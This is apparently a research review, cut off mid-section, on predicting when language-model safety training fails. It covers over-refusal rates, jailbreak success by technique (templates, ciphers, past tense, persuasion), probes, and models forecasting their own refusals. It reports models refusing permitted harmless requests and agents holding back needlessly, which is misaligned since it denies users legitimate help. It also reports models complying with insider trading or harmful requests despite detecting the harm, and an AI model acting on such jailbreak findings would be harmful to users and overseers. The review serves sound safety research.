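Marshall and colleagues measured both kinds of error in biology, using 398 prompts that they think models should refuse for general users and 144 that models should answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused the most prompts in the first set, 96.4%, but it also failed to answer 23.7% of the second. The prompts it over-refused most consistently included 23 of the 60 harmless prompts on themes close to dangerous ones, but only 10 of the other 84. DeepSeek-V3.1 made the opposite error, refusing only 5.6% of the dangerous prompts.

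The trade-off isn't fixed. Between May and July 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on the dangerous prompts rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, while its rate on harmless ones changed by at most about 2 points. Nearly all of its refusals in July came from filters in Google's interface, so safety training probably contributed little to the improvement. Over the same period, GPT-5.5's refusal rate on the dangerous prompts fell by 15 points and Grok 4.20's fell by 12.

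The balance of errors may differ when a model takes actions instead of answering questions. In *SteerBench-Work* (2026), AI agents held back in 28.1% of the cases where they should have proceeded, and proceeded in 1.0% of the cases where they should have held back.

### OpenAI's "safe completions"

Until 2025, OpenAI trained its models to judge the user's apparent intent and then either comply fully or refuse. Yuan and colleagues argue that this works poorly when the intent is unclear, because a harmful user can make a request sound innocent. All-or-nothing responses also work poorly in biology and cybersecurity, where a general answer may be safe but a detailed one dangerous. For GPT-5, OpenAI instead trained the model to give the most helpful answer that the safety policy allows.

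The model first learns from examples to choose between a direct answer, a high-level answer without operational detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. In reinforcement learning, it then receives this reward:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1. Suppose that detailed instructions score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, a flat refusal scores 0.2 and 1, and a safe overview scores 0.6 and 1. Multiplying the scores gives rewards of 0, 0.2 and 0.6, so training favours the overview. But a mildly unsafe answer with scores of 0.9 and 0.7 would earn 0.63, slightly more than the overview. The method therefore depends on the safety score falling steeply enough for small violations. Under the policy, the model should also refuse when a user clearly states a harmful aim, even if the information would otherwise be allowed.

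OpenAI tested safe-completion training on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. On dual-use prompts, GPT-5's share of safe replies was 9 percentage points higher than o3's, though the two models differ in many other ways. OpenAI also trained two models that differed only in their safety training. The safe-completion model was safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe on malicious ones, though slightly less safe on malicious requests about illegal activity. Human reviewers, who used their own judgement instead of OpenAI's policy, rated 90% of its replies safe, compared with 87% for the other model. They found it more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

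GPT-5's failures were also less severe than o3's. Of its unsafe replies to biology prompts, 14.7% carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

*BioTIER*, an outside evaluation, reports less favourable results. GPT-5 refused 73.4% of the dangerous biology prompts and o3 refused 73.1%, so they gave out the requested information about as often, though GPT-5 over-refused slightly less. The scoring didn't penalise safe completions, because a general answer that withheld the requested information would have counted as a refusal. The test didn't measure how harmful the answers were, so it doesn't contradict OpenAI's finding on severity.

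*OpenSafeIntent* (2026) reports that abstract answers can still reveal useful mechanisms, weak points or strategies, and warns against treating abstraction as a proxy for safety. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) argues that whether a model should answer a grey-zone request depends on who is asking and why, which the text of the request can't reliably establish. An attacker can also split a harmful question into several innocuous ones, each of which gets a safe answer. *ALTSTEER* (2026) takes a more cautious approach, keeping the refusal but adding an explanation and constructive alternatives.

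### Does ambiguity predict failure or disagreement?

Ambiguity predicts failure when a request clearly breaks the rules but its wording doesn't make this explicit. Meguimtsop and Acuna used a benchmark that presents each misconduct scenario at four levels of openness. Models failed on 15% of the most overt requests and 67% of the most covert, an odds ratio of about 11.5. When asked whether fulfilling the request would be misconduct, the same models said yes for 98% of the most overt requests and 91% of the most covert. They could usually identify the misconduct but often helped anyway. The 91% somewhat overstates their ability to recognize misconduct, because they also called about a quarter of the benign requests misconduct.

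Differences of opinion about policy don't explain much of this gap, since every version asks for misconduct. Inconsistent judging doesn't explain much of it either, since the two language models used as judges agreed closely on which replies were refusals (Cohen's kappa was 0.91, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

Judges disagree more about replies to borderline requests. In Jordan's study, the two judges disagreed on 18.3% of replies to borderline benchmark requests. Depending on how Jordan counted these disputed replies, the share of refused requests that GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes answered ranged from 1.1% to 29.1%.

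In *RefusalBench*, dual-use requests made up a third of all requests but 143 of the 257 replies on which the judges disagreed most. This is partly because models refused dual-use requests more often, and in 256 of those 257 cases the judges mainly disagreed about the type of refusal or non-answer. The three judges in *BioTIER* were unanimous about 96% of the time, but they only had to decide whether the reply contained the requested substance. Such a narrow question makes judges agree but doesn't settle whether the substance was harmful.

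An ambiguous request can conceal a clear harm, which makes models fail more often. It can also fall near a disputed policy line, where labelers disagree about what counts as a failure, so the measured failure rate is uncertain. A risk model needs separate variables for how openly a request states the harm and what the answer would provide. It also needs labels made under one written policy.

Those variables may be hard to measure automatically. Meguimtsop and Acuna used two language-model annotators, which agreed almost perfectly on whether a request asked for an action or a judgement (kappa 0.95). They agreed much less on whether the request stated the hidden facts (0.43) and whether the output would itself contain the violation (0.45). Random errors in these labels would tend to weaken the measured effects, as judge errors do.

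## Does distance from the training data explain the other predictors?

Unusual wording, rare languages and neglected subjects may all raise the failure rate because they make a harmful request less similar to the examples used in safety training. This is mismatched generalisation restated in terms of distance. If distance were the whole explanation, adding it to a risk model would shrink the coefficients for wording, language and subject towards zero. Testing this requires a good measure of distance and access to the safety training data, and researchers seldom have both.

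### Four ways to measure distance

Most measures of distance start from an embedding, a list of numbers that a model assigns to a text so that similar texts get similar lists. Nearest-neighbour distance is the average distance from a new request's embedding to those of its k closest training examples, where k is a small number such as 10. The result depends heavily on the embedding. Most embeddings capture meaning, so a past-tense version of a request may be very close to the original, even though the change of tense makes the model fail. A good multilingual embedding would also put a Yoruba translation close to the English request.

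Mahalanobis distance measures how far a request lies from the centre of the training examples, allowing for how spread out they are:

d = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Here x is the request's embedding, μ is the average embedding of the training examples, and Σ is their covariance matrix, which describes their spread in every direction. In one dimension, d is the number of standard deviations between x and μ. The measure works best when the examples form a single bell-shaped cloud, and *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (2022) notes that embeddings sometimes don't. If the safety data had one cluster about weapons and another about fraud, a request halfway between them would be near μ but far from every example.

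Researchers can also use the tested model's own activations to calculate either distance. *Shaping the Safety Boundaries* (2024) reports that jailbreak activations mostly fall outside the region that plain harmful requests occupy. *TrajGuard* (2026) uses Mahalanobis distance from harmless prompts to detect jailbreaks. Neither paper measures distance from the safety training examples. Using activations also risks circularity. They partly reflect whether the model is about to refuse, so a request may look distant because the model is going to answer it.

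Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p)

N is the number of tokens, and p is the probability the model gave each one. If every token had a probability of 1/20, the perplexity would be 20. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) uses perplexity as a stand-in for distance from the training data because that data is usually unavailable. For OLMo, whose pretraining data is public, perplexity correlated strongly with how often a text's word sequences appeared in that data. But most pretraining data has nothing to do with safety, so a simply worded request about a subject missing from the safety data would have low perplexity and could still be far from any request the model was trained to refuse. Perplexity also isn't always a good guide to familiarity. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*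 (2022), a summarisation model had lower perplexity on another news dataset than on the one it was trained for.

### A bound from learning theory

The usual theoretical argument for the distance hypothesis comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. They studied classifiers that learn from one kind of data and then have to work on another, such as a spam filter trained on one group's email and used by someone new. For a classifier h, they proved that:

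error on new data ≤ error on training data + ½d + λ

The divergence d measures how much the two kinds of data differ, using pairs of classifiers of the same type as h. For each pair, we compute how often the two classifiers disagree on the training data and how often they disagree on the new data. The divergence is twice the largest gap between these two rates for any pair, so it ranges from 0 to 2. The last term, λ, is the best joint error, which is the lowest total error on both kinds of data that any single classifier of this type can achieve.

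Estimating this kind of divergence doesn't require knowing which requests are harmful. Ben-David and colleagues train a classifier to tell the two kinds of data apart. If the best classifier mislabels 30% of each kind, the divergence d is 2 × (1 − 0.3 − 0.3) = 0.8. If a model wrongly answers or refuses 2% of requests like those in its training data and λ is 3%, its error rate on the new requests is at most 2% + 40% + 3% = 45%, where the 40% is half of d.

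The bound motivates the distance hypothesis because it rises with the divergence. It doesn't prove the hypothesis, because the error rate may be anywhere below the bound. In the example, the model might make errors on only 2% of the new requests. The bound also concerns averages over sets of requests, so it doesn't imply that safety training is most likely to fail on the most distant request in a set.

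The bound is almost uninformative when applied to languages. A large model can easily tell Chinese or Amharic from English, so for both languages the divergence from English is close to 2 and the bound is about 100%. Yet Qwen2.5-7B refused most harmful requests in Chinese and hardly any in Amharic.

Another difficulty is measuring the λ term. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) points out that this usually takes some labelled examples of the new data, which a developer trying to predict failures in advance lacks. If λ is large, no classifier of that type does well on both kinds of data, and training on the original kind can't be expected to fix that. λ could be large when a model barely understands a language.

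### More refusals, or a different way of learning them

Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) used the bound in *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge* to explain why refusal training fails on jailbreaks. They trained Llama 3.1 base models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on harmful requests paired with refusals and harmless requests paired with answers. The small training set had 800 harmful and 2,500 harmless requests, and the large one had 5,000 and 30,000. They then tested the models on plain harmful requests and on four kinds of jailbreak absent from the training data. The failure rates below are based on one reply per request, generated without random sampling. The last two columns show models trained with a method called Safety Reasoning with Guidelines.

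| Test requests | 8B, small set | 8B, large set | 70B, small set | 70B, large set | 8B, reasoning, large set | 70B, reasoning, large set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 7.5% | 3.5% | 11.0% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Public jailbreak templates | 31.5% | 45.5% | 55.0% | 70.0% | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| Cipher-themed | 50.0% | 58.0% | 96.5% | 94.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Past tense | 66.0% | 50.0% | 69.0% | 40.0% | 17.0% | 19.0% |
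| Persuasion | 84.0% | 92.0% | 86.0% | 72.0% | 44.0% | 38.0% |

With ordinary refusal training, the larger training set reduced failures on plain requests in both models. On jailbreaks, the average failure rate rose from 58% to 61% in the 8B model and fell from 77% to 69% in the 70B model. These results roughly fit the distance hypothesis, since more examples of plain requests don't bring the training data much closer to a jailbreak. But the larger set also had twelve times as many harmless examples, which may have made the models more likely to answer.

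The past-tense results fit the distance hypothesis less well. Changing the tense alters a request very little, yet the 8B model trained on the large set failed on past-tense requests about as often as on the cipher-themed ones. The hypothesis can hold only if distance is measured in the model's internal representations of the requests. Wang and colleagues plotted the activations and found that jailbreaks were mixed in with harmless requests and separate from plain harmful ones. They took this as a sign of a large divergence but didn't calculate the divergence.

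They argue that the models already have the knowledge to refuse jailbreaks, but refusal training fails to bring it out. As evidence, they sampled 64 replies to each request and scored only the best one, which cut the 8B model's failure rate on persuasion from 92% to 32%. This scoring is generous, because a model that replies safely only 5% of the time will usually give at least one safe reply in 64 tries, whether or not it has that knowledge.

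The reasoning method is better evidence. GPT-4o wrote step-by-step reasoning for each harmful request, under guidelines to review its reasoning, score it for safety and base the final answer on the score. The researchers kept the examples that followed the guidelines and ended in a refusal, then trained the models on them without showing the guidelines. The 8B model's average failure rate on jailbreaks was 16%, compared with 61% after ordinary refusal training on the large set. For the 70B model, the rates were 15% and 69%.

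Both methods used the same harmful requests, so the jailbreaks were about equally far from the training requests for both. Distance between texts therefore can't explain the improvement. How well a model's refusals generalize to new requests also depends on what it learns to do with each training example.

In some of the remaining failures, the model detected the harm but still answered. Wang and colleagues tested simpler versions of the method on an 8B model trained on the small set. Reasoning without the safety score cut failures on cipher-themed requests from 50.0% to 2.5%, but left failures on the public templates at 30.0%, almost the same as with ordinary refusals. Adding the score cut the template failures to 11.0%, and telling the model to act on the score cut them to 4.5%. In one case, a model that had not been told to act on its score gave its reasoning the lowest possible safety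 score and still supplied the harmful answer.

### Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones

Over-refusal provides more direct evidence that similarity to the training data affects refusal. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* that a model trained to refuse a harmful request also learns to associate refusal with the request's harmless parts, which they call refusal triggers, such as making a video or asking for help. To isolate these triggers, they had GPT-4o remove the harmful intent from each harmful training request and keep everything else. They then had it rewrite the result at three levels, each less like the original.

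The table shows how often two models refused these harmless requests before and after fine-tuning on the harmful originals. The first was a version of Llama 3 modified to refuse very little, and the second was the standard Llama 2 chat model. The training also included ordinary harmless requests, and the refusals had a weight of 0.2 out of 1.

| Harmless test request | Llama 3, before | Llama 3, after | Llama 2, before | Llama 2, after |
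|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original with harmful intent removed | 3.6% | 71.4% | 22.2% | 66.9% |
| Same content in other words | 3.2% | 70.6% | 16.6% | 66.1% |
| One element may be dropped | 3.2% | 64.3% | 14.9% | 62.3% |
| Any elements may be dropped | 2.0% | 45.4% | 3.2% | 31.7% |

Fine-tuning made both models refuse many more of these requests, but it had less effect on those least similar to the training data. Similarity may not be the only reason, because dropping details also makes a request blander, and Llama 2 already refused the blander versions less often before fine-tuning. Its odds of refusing the closest version were then 8.6 times its odds of refusing the most distant one. That ratio fell to 4.4 after fine-tuning. In Llama 3 it rose from 1.8 to 3.0, though the 1.8 comes from very few refusals. A better test would compare the triggers with requests that sound equally suspicious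 but are unrelated to the training data.

Xue and colleagues also looked at Koala, a set of ordinary user requests. The requests that the fine-tuned Llama 2 refused produced activations closer to those of the triggers than the requests it answered did. This supports the hypothesis, but here too the activations may already reflect the decision to refuse.

The training experiments show that examples near the boundary are especially useful. When the harmless part of Llama 3's training data was about 22,000 general instructions, the model refused 57.2% of the Koala requests. With just 248 harmless examples made from the triggers, it refused 21.1%. With harmless examples made from the two least similar levels, it refused 54.6% and 60.3%. However, the model trained on the closest examples failed to refuse 8.0% of a set of harmful requests, up from 1.4% with the general instructions. These rates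 come from searches for refusal phrases, so they don't measure how harmful the replies were.

With the general instructions as its harmless training data, Llama 3 also refused 95.8% of school mathematics problems. Similarity to harmful requests can't easily explain this, because the problems look nothing like them. With the 248 trigger-based examples instead, it refused 1.0%. Perhaps the model had learned to answer anything that looked like a general instruction and refuse everything else, and the trigger-based examples, which are closer to harmful requests, made it base refusals on harm. If so, refusal depended on distance from the harmless examples as well as from the harmful ones.

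### When familiar text makes things worse

A request's closeness to training text should protect a model only if that text came with a refusal. In *Published Safety Prompts May Create Evaluation Blind Spots*, Henselmans and Libert (2026) describe a case where closeness may have made some models less safe. They took a scenario, public since November 2023, that pressures a model to take part in insider trading, wrote 200 variants with the same meaning but different lengths, and ran each one 100 times on several models. Llama 3.3 broke the law in more than 85% of runs with the exact published prompt, but in 1% with much shorter variants. Qwen 3 did so in 0% of runs with much shorter variants and about 30% with variants slightly shorter than the original. Claude Sonnet 4 always refused.

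The researchers suspect that the published prompt entered the training data and made models more likely to fail on prompts close to it. This is possible because a paper describing how a model committed insider trading would show the model complying. But the study is a small one of a single scenario, posted on a forum, and it offers no direct evidence that any model trained on the prompt. The much shorter variants may also have applied less pressure. Claude 3 Haiku did worst near the published prompt too, although Anthropic says its training data ends in August 2023, before the prompt appeared. In an earlier post by the same group, *Minor wording changes produce major shifts in AI behavior*, superficial edits to the scenario moved three models from never breaking the law to breaking it in 70% to 88% of runs. When small edits have effects that large, some prompts will produce unusually high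 failure rates even if they were never in the training data.

Shaib and colleagues' finding that a sentence pattern from exercises without refusals could sharply reduce refusals better supports the general point. So a useful measure would compare a request's distance from the nearest training example that the model learned to refuse with its distance from the nearest one that it learned to answer. Suppose two harmful requests are both 0.3 from the nearest refused example, but one is 0.5 from the nearest answered example and the other is 0.1. Safety training seems much more likely to fail on the second, even though both are the same distance from the safety data.

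### The test that open data would allow

Most developers don't publish their safety data, so researchers fall back on proxies, such as a language's share of the web. A proxy can predict failure for reasons unrelated to safety training, since a language that is rare on the web is also one that the model understands poorly. The developers of Tulu 3, Olmo 3 and Apertus have published their post-training data, which makes a direct test possible:

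1. Write new harmful requests that vary in wording, language and subject, and measure how often the model gives harmful content in a single reply.
2. Calculate each request's distance from the nearest refused and nearest answered training examples, using an embedding from a different model.
3. Fit a logistic regression on the visible properties, then add the two distances and see whether the other coefficients shrink.
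4. Retrain the model without the refused examples closest to some of the test requests, and check whether failures rise mainly on those.

The requests need to be new because a model may have trained on public ones. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested ten classifiers that screen prompts and reported a 57.2% drop in performance on prompts that didn't come from public benchmarks.

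Nobody appears to have published the whole test, though several groups have carried out parts of it. The closest is the retraining experiment on grammatical forms by Klerings and colleagues. Safety training on commands alone prevented most failures on indirect statements but few on conditionals, although neither form was in the safety examples. This counts against distance being the only explanation. The researchers suggest that commands and statements both make the harmful aim more explicit than conditionals do, so a regression would probably still need a term for how openly a request states its aim, as well as one for distance.

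*Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) traced unwanted behaviours in Tulu 3 to its training data. Given a bad reply, the paper's tool finds the 1,000 training replies with the most similar descriptions and looks for a feature that their prompts share with the user's prompt. One unwanted behaviour was denying true facts. The training data had about 250 questions asking when someone invented a thing they hadn't invented, each paired with a correction, and the model learned to "correct" true statements in the same form. Retraining with fewer of these examples, or with added examples of true facts, reduced the error. This is good causal evidence that models apply a learned response to requests that merely look similar, but it concerns mistaken corrections, not harmful answers.

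Two other papers study how individual training examples affect refusal. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) estimates how one training step on an example would change how likely a model is to refuse, and *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) retrains models after deleting, upweighting or rewriting the most influential examples. Either method could help choose which examples to remove in the fourth step, since the most influential examples may not be the nearest.

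A test limited to the safety examples could miss other data that teaches a model to refuse. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) collected 1,800 documents containing refusals from the data for Olmo's earlier training stages, before any safety training. Later stages matter too. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) compared published versions of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model from successive stages. In the branch trained to follow instructions, the rate of unsafe answers on one benchmark fell from 35.4% after pretraining to 4.8% after supervised fine-tuning, then rose to 9.8% in the final model, after two more stages. Researchers would need to calculate the distances separately for each stage to find out which data made the difference.

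## Do signals inside the model predict failure better than visible properties?

Visible properties are only indirect clues to how a model will respond, and some are hard to label consistently. A developer could instead read the model's activations, which reflect how that model has processed the request. This takes little extra compute because the model produces the activations anyway. Google DeepMind uses activations to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes, small classifiers trained on activations, that performed about as well as language-model classifiers with less than a ten-thousandth of the compute. An even simpler option is to ask the model whether it would refuse.

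Developers usually train probes to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Predicting refusal failure is a different task, because models refuse most harmful requests.

### A score that ranks successful jailbreaks below failed ones

In *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested whether a score trained to detect harmful intent also predicts which jailbreaks succeed. They sent 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests from a public benchmark to Llama-3.1-8B twice, once plain and once inside one of five jailbreak templates. Harmless requests got the same templates as harmful ones, so detecting a template wasn't enough to tell them apart.

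The score came from the model's attention, the mechanism that controls how much each position in a text draws on earlier ones. Adding a template moves the positions where researchers would normally measure attention. To keep the measuring point fixed, Luo and colleagues inserted three artificial tokens before the user's message and recorded the attention from the end of the prompt to those tokens. They trained a classifier on these measurements from 2,000 other prompts, half of them harmful. The model wrote its replies without the inserted tokens, and a judge model, Llama Guard 3, labelled the replies.

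AUROC is the chance that a random member of one group scores higher than a random member of another. Guessing gives 0.5, and a figure below 0.5 means the first group tends to score lower. For harmful against harmless requests, the AUROC fell from 0.936 when the requests were plain to 0.803 when they were inside the templates, while the failure rate on harmful requests rose from 5% to 27%. Among the 100 harmful requests in templates, the AUROC for the 27 successful jailbreaks against the 73 failed ones was 0.220, so successful jailbreaks tended to score lower than failed ones.

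A filter based on this score would mostly block jailbreaks that would have failed anyway. With a threshold that blocked 5.7% of harmless prompts in a separate test, it blocked 31 of the 73 failed jailbreaks (42.5%) and 4 of the 27 successful ones (14.8%). Of the jailbreaks that got through, 35.4% were successful, compared with 27% before filtering. The filter still stopped about 2.6 times as many successful jailbreaks as random blocking would if it blocked the same share of harmless prompts.

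### Why the order is reversed

The reversal makes sense if the decision to refuse depends partly on the same harm signal that the score measures. The model would then refuse when the signal is strong, so the jailbreaks that succeed would mostly be those with a weak signal. This fits Ball and colleagues' finding that harmful questions scored lower inside successful jailbreaks. The order was also reversed for plain harmful requests, with an AUROC of 0.128, though only five of those got a harmful answer. Luo and colleagues suggest that templates may weaken the features behind the score and separately change whatever controls compliance, but say their experiment can't establish the cause.

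Part of the effect comes from differences between templates. Removing each template's average score raised the AUROC to 0.333, still clearly below 0.5. Longer prompts also reduce attention to the inserted tokens, but correcting for that didn't restore the expected order.

Luo and colleagues then calculated the score in Llama, Mistral and Qwen and compared each version with all three models' replies. Six of the nine AUROCs were clearly below 0.5 and none was clearly above it. Across seven published jailbreak methods used on Llama, the odds of success fell by 42% for each standard deviation increase in the score (odds ratio 0.58). These tests share a pool of 200 harmful requests, so they are far from independent. A second judge counted only 14 of the 27 successes, but the AUROC was still 0.220. No person checked the labels.

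A risk model could use such a score with a negative coefficient. Every request in its data is harmful, so a low score may mean that the safety-trained model didn't detect the harm. Reversing the ranking turns an AUROC of 0.220 into 0.780. This wouldn't work for a filter, because most of the low-scoring prompts it receives are harmless.

### Probes trained on success

Luo and colleagues took a more direct approach, using the same attention measurements to train the classifier on whether jailbreaks succeeded. The table compares this classifier with other predictors on the five templates and on 350 more naturally worded jailbreaks from the WildJailbreak collection. All figures are AUROCs for distinguishing successful from failed jailbreaks, and the harmfulness score is reversed.

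| Predictor | Five templates | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness score, reversed | 0.780 | 0.641 |
| Llama Guard, reading only the prompt | 0.507 | 0.625 |
| Success rate of each template | 0.774 | – |
| Words in the prompt | – | 0.651 |
| Attention, trained on success | 0.930 | 0.725 |

The classifier trained on attention measurements to predict success did best on both sets, but its lead over the best visible predictor was smaller on WildJailbreak (95% confidence interval 0.016 to 0.139). The reversed harmfulness score did about as well as the visible predictors. When Luo and colleagues tested the success-trained classifier on a template it hadn't trained on, its AUROC was still 0.875. With the second judge's labels, an AUROC of 0.930 fell to 0.883, and there were too few successes to show whether the classifier did more than recognise the template.

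In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) tested a much wider range of jailbreak methods. They applied 35 methods to 300 harmful requests and kept the originals, for a total of 10,800 prompts. They sent these to five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and trained probes to predict which prompts would succeed from activations at the end of the prompt. Successes and failures were equally common in the data, so guessing would be right half the time.

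The probes were 70% to 89% accurate on new prompts that used familiar methods. Their average accuracy on a method left out of training ranged from 41% to 79%, depending on the model and type of probe. The best results came from Ministral 8B, which had little safety training. In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy fell from 86–88% to 55–62%. Kirch and colleagues conclude that different methods exploit different features of the model, although their probes may have missed a shared feature.

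Success rates ranged from almost zero to more than 90% across methods, so a probe could do well on familiar methods partly by detecting which one a prompt used. The balance of successes and failures probably also changed on an unfamiliar method, so a badly placed threshold may explain some of the lost accuracy. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, which may be one reason Luo and colleagues found better transfer. Their five templates were also more alike than Kirch and colleagues' 35 methods.

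### Asking the model whether it will refuse

*Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (Gondil, 2026) tested four models, all since superseded, on 300 requests, each with two paraphrases, covering ten sensitive topics at five levels of harm. The models predicted whether they would refuse each version and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Each model then received the same request in a new context that didn't include its prediction. Partial refusals counted as refusals.

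The table groups requests by how often the model refused their different versions. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, so 0 is perfect.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all requests | 93.0% | 95.7% | 88.9% | 80.0% |
| Refused 0–20% of the time | 93.8% | 98.8% | 96.4% | 68.7% |
| Refused 20–40% | 75.0% | 77.8% | 66.0% | 55.6% |
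| Refused 60–80% | 75.0% | 78.8% | 69.1% | 66.7% |
| Refused 80–100% | 100% | 96.5% | 95.8% | 98.9% |
| Calibration error | 0.048 | 0.017 | 0.095 | 0.216 |
| Accuracy at highest confidence | 96.4% | 98.3% | 89.8% | 76.3% |

Accuracy was much lower near the boundary between refusing and answering, but some of that drop was unavoidable. With three versions of a request, a model can refuse 0%, 33%, 67% or 100% of them. If it refuses one of the three, making the same forecast for all of them is right at most two thirds of the time. The Claude models beat that figure, so their forecasts must have reflected some differences between paraphrases. GPT-5.2 only matched it. The small number of versions also explains why almost no requests had refusal rates of 40% to 60%, which Gondil interprets as a sign that models are rarely undecided.

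Errors were most common at level 4, "likely harmful". Sonnet 4 was wrong on 20.7% of level 4 requests, compared with 9.0% at level 3, "borderline". Models refused 57% of level 4 requests but only 0.3% of level 3 requests, so their responses to level 3 requests were easy to predict.

The harm level alone would predict refusal about as well as Sonnet 4 predicted its own refusals. If those refusal rates apply to Sonnet 4, and it answers everything at levels 1 and 2 and refuses everything at level 5, a rule that predicts refusal only at levels 4 and 5 would be right about 93% of the time. At level 4, though, the rule would be right 57% of the time, compared with 79% for Sonnet 4. The model's own predictions seem to add most where the harm level is least informative.

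The Claude models' forecasts were 98.9% to 100% accurate on hate speech. On weapons, accuracy across all models ranged from 85.6% to 91.9%. Gondil describes weapons as the hardest topic for every model, but GPT-5.2 did worse on hate speech (82.2%) and fraud (84.4%). Gondil suggests that models forecast best on topics where safety training draws a clear line, and weapons come up in many legitimate contexts, such as history and chemistry.

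For someone looking for refusal failures, the worse mistake is when a model predicts it will refuse but then answers. Sonnet 4 did this 60 times and made the opposite mistake only 3 times. GPT-5.2 made the first mistake 45 times and the second 55 times, and it made 80% of its errors with the highest confidence. The results also depend on how Gondil defined refusal. When only full refusals counted, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell to 56.8%. The study didn't measure whether the answers were harmful. It also didn't include jailbreaks, so it doesn't show whether a model can predict that it will be jailbroken.

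It is unclear whether these forecasts use information only the model has. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) describes one test, which is whether a model predicts its own behaviour better than an equally informed outside model does. Gondil didn't run this comparison, and evidence from other tasks is mixed. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) cites one study that found such an advantage and another that attributed the advantage to each model being most similar to itself. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), models' explanations of their own behaviour helped predict that behaviour more than other models' explanations did, even when the other models were stronger.

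### Comparing internal and visible predictors

On familiar cases, activations predict failure better than visible properties do, but often only modestly. Measuring the advantage requires a comparison with predictors that use only the text. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) makes this comparison, though on questions the models couldn't answer rather than harmful ones. Probes predicted whether a model would refuse or make something up, and beat the best text-based predictor by 7.4 and 16.3 percentage points in two models. In a third, the difference was within the noise.

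The main weakness of probes is that they transfer poorly to new cases. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found that probes for harmful requests were more than 98% accurate on familiar data, but simple word counts were also mostly more than 95% accurate. On two unfamiliar collections of harmful requests, the probes recognised between 0% and 43%. They also flagged most harmless requests that kept the sentence patterns of harmful ones. Resetting the threshold might recover some of this loss, but it would not fix every probe failure. When Luo and colleagues encoded both harmful and harmless prompts, their harmfulness score did no better than guessing.

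Better design and more varied training data help probes. In Kramár and colleagues' tests, a simple probe missed 70.5% of known jailbreaks, while the one they selected missed 2.4%. But the selected probe missed 42.5% of attacks that a language model had rewritten and that had produced harmful replies. Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading only the text, missed 20.7% of the same attacks. The tests measured harm detection rather than prediction of safety training failure, but they suggest that a capable model reading the text can transfer better than a probe.

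Probes may also need rebuilding for each model family. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, found that refusal depends on a narrow harm signal in OLMo-3 but on broader moral content in Llama. In GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model, the model's reasoning could move it toward or away from refusing. Activations recorded before the reasoning starts may therefore miss what determines whether the model refuses.

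Reading activations requires access to the weights, which outsiders don't have for most frontier models. They can still use visible properties or ask the model for a forecast, and they might be able to use an open model as a substitute. In Luo and colleagues' tests, a harmfulness score from Qwen predicted Llama's failures about as well as Llama's own score did, with reversed AUROCs of 0.828 and 0.780. Nobody has shown that this works for a frontier model.

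Visible properties are more useful for deciding what data to collect. If failures are concentrated in Khmer or in conditional sentences, a developer knows which examples to add, but can't learn this from a probe's score. Activations are better for deciding what kind of repair to try. In rare languages and unusual syntax, models often represent a request as harmful but don't refuse it, so the repair should strengthen the link between that representation and refusal. *HARC* proposes doing this with training that couples the harmfulness and refusal directions.

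Researchers can sometimes use a probe to reduce failures as well as predict them. Kirch and colleagues shifted activations towards values their probes associated with failed jailbreaks. Across the five models, average compliance with 100 plain harmful requests fell from 21.0% to 4.8%, compared with 11.8% after brief safety fine-tuning on the same data. General knowledge scores barely changed, but the researchers didn't report whether over-refusal increased.

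## How is a risk model built, and how much does it explain?

Most studies of refusal examine one property at a time, but real requests combine several. A risk model uses these properties together to estimate how likely safety training is to fail on a given request, such as one about fraud that is written in Khmer and phrased as a conditional. No published risk model seems to cover wording, language, subject, specificity and dual-use ambiguity together, but researchers have fitted narrower ones using methods that have long been standard in medicine and educational testing.

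### Collecting the data

Building a risk model takes five steps:

1. Write requests in which the properties vary independently. If every Yoruba request is also phrased as a story, no statistical method can separate the effect of the language from the effect of the story.
2. Send every request to several models, several times each, and keep every reply.
3. Judge each reply for harmful content, and hand-label a sample for every language, subject and form to measure the judge's errors.
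4. Fit a regression that relates failure to the properties.
5. Test its predictions on requests that played no part in the fitting.

The simplest way to do the first step is to write each base request in every combination of properties. With three grammatical forms, four languages and two levels of openness about the harm, each base request has 24 versions, so 200 base requests give 4,800 prompts. Sending each prompt five times to each of five models produces 120,000 replies. If that is too many, a balanced random sample of the combinations also works.

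### The mixed-effects model

An ordinary logistic regression would treat those 120,000 replies as independent evidence. They aren't, because 600 of them come from versions of the same base request, and some base requests are riskier than others for reasons that no listed property captures. A mixed-effects model allows for this by giving each request and each tested model its own baseline:

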